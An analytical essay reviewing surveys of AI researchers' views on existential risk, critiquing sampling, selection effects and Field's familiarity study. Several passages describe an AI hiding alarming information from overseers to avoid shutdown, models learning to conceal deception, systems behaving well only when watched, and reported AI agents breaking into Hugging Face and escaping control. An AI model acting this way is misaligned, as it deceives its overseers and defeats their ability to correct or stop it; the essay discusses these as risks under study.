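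The team draws a stronger conclusion than the ranking allows. Its summary for RAI UK, a British research programme, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, but people can still be concerned about a danger they rank second. The paper also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as potential superintelligence. That fits the list of worries, but it fits less well with another result of the same survey, in which 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so some of the 51 per cent may have meant something fairly ordinary.

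### Gender, region, sector and belief in AGI

Both teams looked for differences between groups of respondents, though they measured different things. In 2023 women expected less extreme outcomes than men did, in both directions: according to AI Impacts, they gave lower probabilities to the very good and the very bad. They were also only about two-thirds as likely as the average invited person to take part. In 2024 women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry, and more of them thought it important that regulators consider how AI affects different groups. The comparisons by group that O'Donovan and colleagues report in figures are these:

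| Greatest worry | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Women: 8% | Men: 4% |
| Hype | In firms: 7% | Other sectors: 4% |
| Jobs | In firms: 9% | Other sectors: 7% |
| Environment | In firms: 0% | Universities and research organisations: 2% |
| Existential risk or alignment | AGI is inevitable: 5% | AGI is not inevitable: 1% |
| Hype | AGI is inevitable: 2% | AGI is not inevitable: 10% |
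| Privacy | AGI is inevitable: 5% | AGI is not inevitable: 2% |

The team counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With about fifty categories and five ways of dividing the respondents, a full set of comparisons would produce about a dozen false positives at that threshold, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Several of the others are much too large to be explained this way.

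The row for existential risk is not very surprising, since people who doubt that AGI will ever exist have little reason to fear extinction from it. But even among those who believe it will exist, some 95 per cent named a different worry, so doubts about AGI can't explain the low rank of existential risk.

As a group, believers in AGI were more afraid of AI, but also much more likely to agree that it should be developed as quickly as possible. Some may hold both views, perhaps because they see no point in delaying something they consider inevitable. It is just as possible that the group includes both doomers and accelerationists, who agree on the forecast but on little else.

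Working in industry made less difference than the stereotype of the reckless company engineer suggests. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar numbers in every sector agreed that most people don't understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia. Researchers in firms may be unconcerned about the environment because of what they know, because of who takes such jobs, or because their employers are reluctant to discuss the subject. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

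The largest regional difference in the 2023 survey is between respondents who took their first degree in Asia and the rest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint that those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. All the respondents publish at the same conferences and read much the same papers. If their forecasts depended only on technical evidence, where they were undergraduates should matter very little. Differences in age or specialism might explain part of the gap, but it suggests that something other than knowledge of machine learning affects their answers.

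Respondents' seniority made little difference to the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, but those who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. Learning about the arguments may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have sought out the arguments.

The 2023 respondents were split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. Grace's team asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower rate than in 2023 was chosen by 35 per cent, the same rate by 27 per cent and a faster one by 39 per cent. These figures include the 5 per cent who chose "much slower" and the 16 per cent who chose "much faster". Respondents agreed far more about safety research, which 70 per cent wanted society to prioritise more, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

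This combination makes sense because the typical respondent saw both large benefits and some chance of disaster. Of those asked, 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to a large extent, or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Are the 2023 figures inflated?

Critics of the 2023 survey suspect the people who ran it of bias. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that it belongs to a series by an organisation focused on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on reducing that risk, paid for it. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so nobody needs to please a funder. Much of the budget went on paying respondents, and Grace argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to bias the results.

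This answers a charge of deliberate rigging, which was never very plausible. But researchers who have spent years thinking about extinction could frame their questions in a way that makes it more prominent, even without considering their funders. To reduce that risk, Grace's team registered its analysis in advance, published the anonymised data and tested the questions on AI researchers who thought aloud as they answered. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

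Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer Grace's survey, which would have inflated its risk estimates. Respondents were asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3 per cent chose the top answer, that this had been a particular interest of theirs. The best evidence against such a bias is that those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5 per cent, the same as respondents overall. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire to publicise it, so an excess of campaigners probably did not produce the figure.

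Grace knows of a few people who didn't respond because they found the whole topic silly, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If a tenth of non-respondents would have given it a lower chance, and the rest would have answered like the respondents, including them all would lower that share to about 53 per cent and leave the median unchanged.

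A somewhat larger gap between respondents and non-respondents would shift the median, however. If 48 per cent of non-respondents had answered 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of respondents, the median for the whole profession would drop below 5 per cent. Nobody can rule out a gap of that size when 85 per cent did not reply. The known differences between the groups don't support the critics. Women were under-represented, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People with first degrees from Asia were also under-represented, and including more of them would raise the figure because they gave higher estimates.

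One earlier survey gives the critics some support. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part, a higher response rate than Grace's. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. Opinion may have changed since, although Grace's own surveys found a median of 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median AI researcher of those years would probably have given a figure in the low single digits or slightly above.

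Another criticism comes from a researcher who ignored the invitation, who said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract people who get little email or are keen to be heard, and so more junior people. The sample may well have skewed junior, but seniority hardly affected the answers about extremely bad outcomes. A more serious objection comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who is quoted in the same article and doubts that most people who answer these surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis".

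Grace's defence against the charge of bias strengthens Dietterich's objection. If people who have given the subject almost no thought arrive at the same 5 per cent as everyone else, their knowledge probably has little to do with the figure. It may be what numerate people write down when something seems unlikely but not absurd. Wording can also greatly change people's estimates of small risks. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates, so the examples might not have the same effect on them. The 2023 survey did not test this.

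The same sample gave very different timing forecasts depending on how the question was asked. Respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it put even odds for every job at 2116, though these ought to be nearly the same event. On the question about tasks, the answers of people who named the year in which the odds would be even implied a wait of 17 years, while the answers of those who gave the odds for set years implied a wait of 34.

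O'Donovan's team thinks asking researchers for forecasts was a mistake, because it treats them as having special access to the future. Their own question avoids false precision, but it also influences the answers, because someone who may name only one worry will tend to pick one that is likely and already visible, even if a rarer one would be far worse. They also argue that people close to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed, and see support for this in their results. But they compared researchers with the British public, and to test the idea they would have needed to survey the executives and commentators who are one step removed from research.

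RAI UK values researchers' answers for what they show about perceptions of risk, and Grace and colleagues warn that the predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. Grace and colleagues do claim that the answers refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The signed statements of 2023 had already refuted it, but the survey adds an estimate of how many are worried. The survey is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the likelihood ratio depends on how often researchers would write "5 per cent" if the danger were negligible, and the answers of those who had hardly considered it suggest that many would.

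### Other surveys of researchers

An early comparison of groups already had this sampling problem. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The AGI conference attendees gave an average probability of 24 per cent to an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrived, compared with 8 per cent among the most-cited authors. The AGI attendees had perhaps thought harder about the question, but they had also chosen to attend a conference on it, and only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied.

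Views on risk may also vary with specialism within AI. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, described by Grace and colleagues, 36 per cent agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreeing did not require thinking this likely, since "plausible" could mean a 1 per cent chance, yet 64 per cent disagreed. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors found 72 per cent optimistic about the eventual outcome of AI and 17 per cent pessimistic, but someone can be optimistic overall and still see a real danger.

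Several surveys compare researchers with the public, and researchers are generally more positive about AI. In the 2024 survey, 9 per cent of researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28 per cent of the British public in a survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups largely agreed about the harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. They disagreed about the benefits. More than a third of the public saw no way in which AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. This could be partly because researchers know more about what the technology can do, and partly because people who see no good in AI are unlikely to become AI researchers.

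Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists, and a sample of the public, by how they perceive AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues, who consider this one of the stronger surveys, report that 40.9 per cent of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Scientists were also more often simply positive (20.6 against 4.4 per cent) and less often sceptical of AI (9.5 against 25.3 per cent). About 8 per cent of the scientists contacted replied. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts likewise found them more optimistic than the American public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

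Concern about AI does not consistently rise or fall with familiarity. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, people who had tried AI were less concerned than people who had not. Grace and colleagues note that the AI researchers they surveyed, who know far more about AI than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never used it. The comparison is loose because the questions differed.

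In a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This bears on one premise of the argument for risk, because it is a reason to expect AGI later or by some other method. But someone could hold this view and still think that AGI would be very dangerous once built. In the same survey, 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

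### Opinions from before 2026

These surveys are older than their publication dates suggest. Grace's paper came out in October 2025 with answers that were two years old, and O'Donovan's came out in March 2026 with answers from the summer of 2024. The Bao, Pew and AAAI surveys all appeared in 2025. All the respondents answered before the events of 2026. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about the rush towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*.

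How much researchers' views have changed since is hard to infer from the past. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period of startling progress that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Yet the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The events of 2026 may have affected opinion differently, since they included AI systems escaping their developers' control.

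Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. On 7 November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35 per cent preferred slower progress. The two figures do not establish a trend, because Grace's team asked about global AI progress in general and did not offer a complete stop as an answer. A difference of this size could also come from who was invited and who replied.

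A real shift would be clearest in answers to the same questions from similar samples. Grace's survey series comes closest, because its questions have hardly changed since 2016. Grace led another round in 2024, and AI Impacts announced that its results were coming soon, but those answers also predate the break-in and the employees' appeal.

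## Why people familiar with safety arguments are more worried

In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster. One explanation is that the arguments are good, so people who learn them start to worry, and most sceptics have never learned them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts which ideas from safety research they knew and what they believed about the danger. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, outsiders could give less weight to sceptics who don't know the research. But the same pattern would appear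 if people who were already worried read more and the reading changed nobody's mind.

### What Field asked

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about a hundred PhD students, some twenty LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The last column shows how many chose one of the two lowest answers:

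| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
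| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on each other | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |

The most important concept in Field's argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers about risk in early 2022, explained it to them with an imaginary AI that runs a company. People approve or reject the AI's plans after reading a one-page memo, and the AI notices that some plans fail because people shut it down. Although nobody gave it a wish to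 survive, it will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to leave out of the memo anything that might alarm the reader.

As with the orthogonality thesis, someone can understand this argument and still think the danger is small, because the argument doesn't show that anyone will build such a single-minded agent or fail to catch one.

According to the body of Field's paper, 21 per cent of the experts know the concept well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it, which understates how many experts had come across it. About another 16 per cent must know a little about it, and an unknown part of the remaining 63 per cent had at least heard the name.

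People can also know an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Only about 37 per cent knew even a little about that term, so at least one respondent in seven accepted something close to the idea but barely knew the term. The same happens with machine learning vocabulary. 43 per cent of these experts hardly knew the phrase "empirical risk minimisation", which means minimising the average error on the training data, something many people who train neural networks do every day.

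### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Respondents then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, which Field based on common objections that the language model Claude had picked out of 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People with the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expect AI to have self-preservation drives and believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who leaned towards the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research.

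Field writes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but the clusters are groups of correlated statements, and many people don't fit neatly into either. 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The average answer to the statement that future AI will be a mere tool was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint.

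The averages by job show a larger division, between safety researchers and everybody else:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
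| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first column appears to average the answers of about seven people. Every mean in it is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which would be unlikely in a larger group. With seven people, one respondent switching from 1 to 5 would raise the mean by more than half a point. The industry means are all multiples of one fourteenth, so that column probably covers fourteen people. Most of the safety researchers also came through the same fellowship, so they probably read much the same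 things.

Even so, the gaps on the first two statements are wide enough that they are probably real. Their cause is less clear. If learning about instrumental convergence is what makes people worry, safety researchers should differ most from the others on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but that gap is only about a third of a point, the smallest for any statement about how AI works. They differ much more on whether existing methods can produce AGI, which has more to do with the pace of progress than with alignment. Seven answers are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that expectations about progress may matter at least as much as knowledge of the safety literature.

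### How strong the link is

Field's main evidence for the unfamiliarity explanation is that respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. This is a weak correlation, although Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong in the conclusion. Variation in familiarity is associated with only about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement. With around a hundred respondents, the estimate is also uncertain, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.05 and −0.4.

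The few safety researchers may also account for much of the gap. Field found that 15 per cent of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The first group probably contained about twenty people, of whom three agreed. None of those three can have been safety researchers, because the seven safety researchers' mean answer was 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed (an answer of 4 or 5). If all seven were in the group of twenty, then three of the other thirteen agreed, or 23 per cent, and excluding the safety researchers would shrink the gap from 26 points to 18.

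The seven safety researchers could also account for much of the −0.23 correlation. If they scored two points higher than everybody else for familiarity with instrumental convergence, a typical spread of answers would produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference among the academics and engineers. Recalculating the figure without the safety researchers would show whether any correlation remains.

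Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. A sceptic who reversed Field's inference and attributed worry to unfamiliarity with how AI systems work would be just as hasty. People who study advanced AI for a living learn different terms from people who build classifiers, and neither correlation shows that knowing the other group's terms would have changed anyone's mind.

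### Learning, selection, or something else

Learning the arguments may persuade people, but the worry can also come first. Someone who already finds AI frightening is more likely to read a book on alignment or apply for a safety fellowship. Some other trait may also lead people both to read about AI risk and to believe in it. For example, someone who expects AGI within ten years has a reason to read about its dangers, and will find them more pressing than someone who expects it in two centuries. A taste for long theoretical arguments could have the same effect.

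Selection can produce a very large difference without anyone learning anything. Take 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 are worried about catastrophe. Suppose that 30 per cent of the worried ones go into safety research, but only 1 per cent of the other 900 do, perhaps because they like the technical problems. That puts 30 worried and 9 unworried people into the safety field, and leaves 70 worried and 891 unworried people outside it:

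| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Other researchers | 70 | 891 | 7% |

A survey of these people would find that safety researchers are about ten times as likely to be worried as their colleagues and know far more about instrumental convergence, since they read about it at work. Yet everyone in the example believes what they believed before choosing a job. The correlation between worry and working in safety is about 0.45, twice the correlation Field measured.

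The numbers in the example are made up, and they would be the same whether AI was going to kill everyone or nobody. Concern that arises this way is therefore not evidence that the danger is real.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

The best way to separate learning from selection is to give the arguments to people who didn't seek them out. Field tried this by randomly assigning each survey respondent one of four short readings and asking about the same nine statements before and after. One reading was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a third came from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who is more concerned with other technologies. The fourth, included for comparison, was a Wired article about preventing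 the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though it changed their beliefs no more clearly than the others did. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and defend them. That may be true, but the test was weak. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them to the last part of the survey. That left about 22 people for each reading, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

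The respondents' comments are more informative. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and that anyone who could predict the future this way would be rich from the stock market. Another compared the reading to older predictions that computers would match the brain once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. These respondents had just read an argument and given reasons for rejecting it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their scepticism well, at least towards that argument.

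The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard much more. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, reports that 29 of them raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 left it alone. The less people already knew about the subject, the more they moved:

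| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is the clearest sign that learning the arguments can cause worry, since the same people gave different answers an hour apart. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. They also rated their earlier exposure only after the event, when the discussion could have changed their idea of what counts as "a great deal". A good speaker can also persuade newcomers of false things, so finding out how much of the shift came from the strength of the case would require giving a similar audience an hour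 with an equally good sceptic.

Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments were no more worried than people who had heard a little, which also fits badly with Field's result. Selection could explain this, because people who know little about AI risk and aren't worried are unlikely to attend a talk about it. The newcomers who came were probably more worried than most newcomers, which would hide a link between familiarity and worry in the wider population. After the event, the newcomers gave higher estimates, on average, than the people who knew the subject best. The two experts who changed their answers both became less worried, though two people are weak evidence.

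Gates's interviews fall somewhere between a reading and a debate. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed the 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Almost all came from a list of people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, so they hadn't signed up for an event about catastrophe. People who dislike the topic may still have declined, though. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, and 41 per cent of AI alignment.

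Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who gave an opinion, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those had not heard of AI alignment before. Many researchers who are unfamiliar with the subject therefore find the argument reasonable once somebody explains it, as Field would predict. But the other 40 never accepted it, even after a long private conversation with a person who knew the subject well. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the argument, but the correlation was only 0.19.

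They were similarly divided on instrumental convergence, with 55 of 91 accepting at some point that advanced AI would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being shut down. At least 15 of those 55 also rejected it at another point, so the figure overstates firm agreement. The most common objections were that nobody would give the system an objective that leads to this, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. These may be bad objections, but they are disagreements with the premises, and Field's explanation plays down that kind of disagreement.

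Researchers who thought AGI would never arrive, about a fifth of the total, were also less likely to accept either argument. That supports the idea that a third factor is involved, though most of those who rejected an argument did expect AGI eventually. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so probably fewer researchers now think AGI will never arrive.

Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the researchers whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said yes, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. These are large numbers for a single conversation, and they are evidence that researchers' views on risk can change. However, Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it, so it would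 be wrong to count the 42 as converts.

### People who know the arguments and still disagree

If knowing the arguments were enough to settle the matter, people who work on AI risk would give similar answers, and they don't. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations that study long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30 per cent, but one respondent answered 2 per cent and another 96. (The question covers more than extinction, so the median isn't comparable with the 5 per cent in Grace's survey.)

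Bensinger, who works in the field, overestimated how worried his colleagues were on a similar question, about the harm from unsolved technical problems in AI safety. He predicted beforehand that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10 per cent. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58 per cent) did.

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a similar population in August 2020 and received 75 replies from 135 people, a much higher response rate than most surveys of AI researchers get. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on their unpublished results, the median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10 per cent, and answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Most of these people, who had devoted their careers to the problem,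 thought it would probably turn out all right.

The survey respondents also disagreed about what would go wrong. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for "other scenarios". The five included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. Their medians ranged from 10 to 12.5 per cent, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

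In this survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of a takeover by a single superintelligent system, the scenario Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous, since their first year in the field. This may only mean that other scenarios came to seem likelier. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more time with the literature simply makes people more afraid of what it first described.

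More recent estimates are higher but vary just as widely. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas and had given them essays by prominent members of the same group to read. The organisers replied that many attendees had formed their views well before the meeting, but accepted that they were a selected group.

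Some sceptics have also studied the arguments at length. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with accurate records on short-range questions. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier, larger tournament, in which four months of discussion changed neither side's views much.

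These sceptics spent eighty hours on the subject, a good deal more than most AI researchers have, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain their views. The institute also judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of its findings noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The sceptics may therefore have studied the argument at length without seeing what its supporters find most important in it.

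Concerned participants seemed to give more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. Sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI that copies itself and avoids being shut down. They said this three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This difference in reasoning could be the third trait that makes people both read the safety literature and believe it. But another reader objected that anyone who predicts a break with all of history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent, so the difference may come from the position people are defending. The institute also wondered whether personality played a part, since the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, but this is a guess based on eleven people on each side.

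Selection can also make a group more optimistic. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably be a disaster has a reason not to spend a career building it, and Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible cause of low risk estimates among AI researchers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 computing students are worried about AI, and 5 per cent of them become AI researchers, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Then 10 of the 170 new researchers are worried, or about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of the students. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. But anyone who discounts the high estimates of safety researchers because of who joins that field should discount the low estimates of other AI researchers for the same reason.

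## Field experience and cross-disciplinary reasoning as sources of knowledge

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study wanted demonstrations before they would worry, while the concerned participants put more weight on multi-step arguments. Both preferences come naturally to people with certain backgrounds. Engineers have seen many AI systems work and fail. Proponents who argue from theory tend to combine ideas from computing, economics, philosophy and security, and few of them have worked in all four. The value of either preference depends on what a person has had the chance to learn from.

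### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often see at once what to do in a burning building. Daniel Kahneman studied mistakes, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The two men spent several years trying to pin down where they disagreed about expert intuition, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they mostly agreed.

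They settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that noticeable cues reliably predict what happens next, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns have both. Some of them could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick shares get plenty of practice but have little to learn from it, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

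People who are skilled at one task may be unskilled at a related one. Auditors who are good at checking accounts may be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide, because people cannot tell whether their own hunches come from skill. Whether AI researchers are experts on AI risk therefore depends on the specific claim.

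An experienced engineer's hunch that a training run will fail deserves a good deal of trust. Developers have trained enormous numbers of networks, and they can usually tell from the error rate within hours or days if a run is going wrong. The patterns can be very regular. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, it forecast how well the model would predict text, its basic task, from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

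Claims about whether developers can correct an existing model are harder to judge. If a chatbot gives out instructions it shouldn't, staff can retrain it, ask again the same day, and then watch users look for ways round the fix, which gives them practice with quick feedback. But if developers penalise a model whenever they catch it deceiving them, and they stop catching it, they may have either stopped the deception or taught the model to hide it, and the test results would be the same in both cases.

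Kahneman and Klein call environments with misleading feedback "wicked", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so infected the patients he suspected. AI developers could make the opposite mistake and believe that a dangerous system is safe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a precondition for the danger it examines that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or already in use. Such a system could behave well whenever developers were collecting feedback, and more testing would then only make them more confident in their mistake.

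Nobody has practised correcting an AI far more capable than the people in charge of it. An engineer who is calm about that prospect and a safety researcher who dreads it are therefore both relying on intuitions that practice hasn't trained, however much they know about neural networks.

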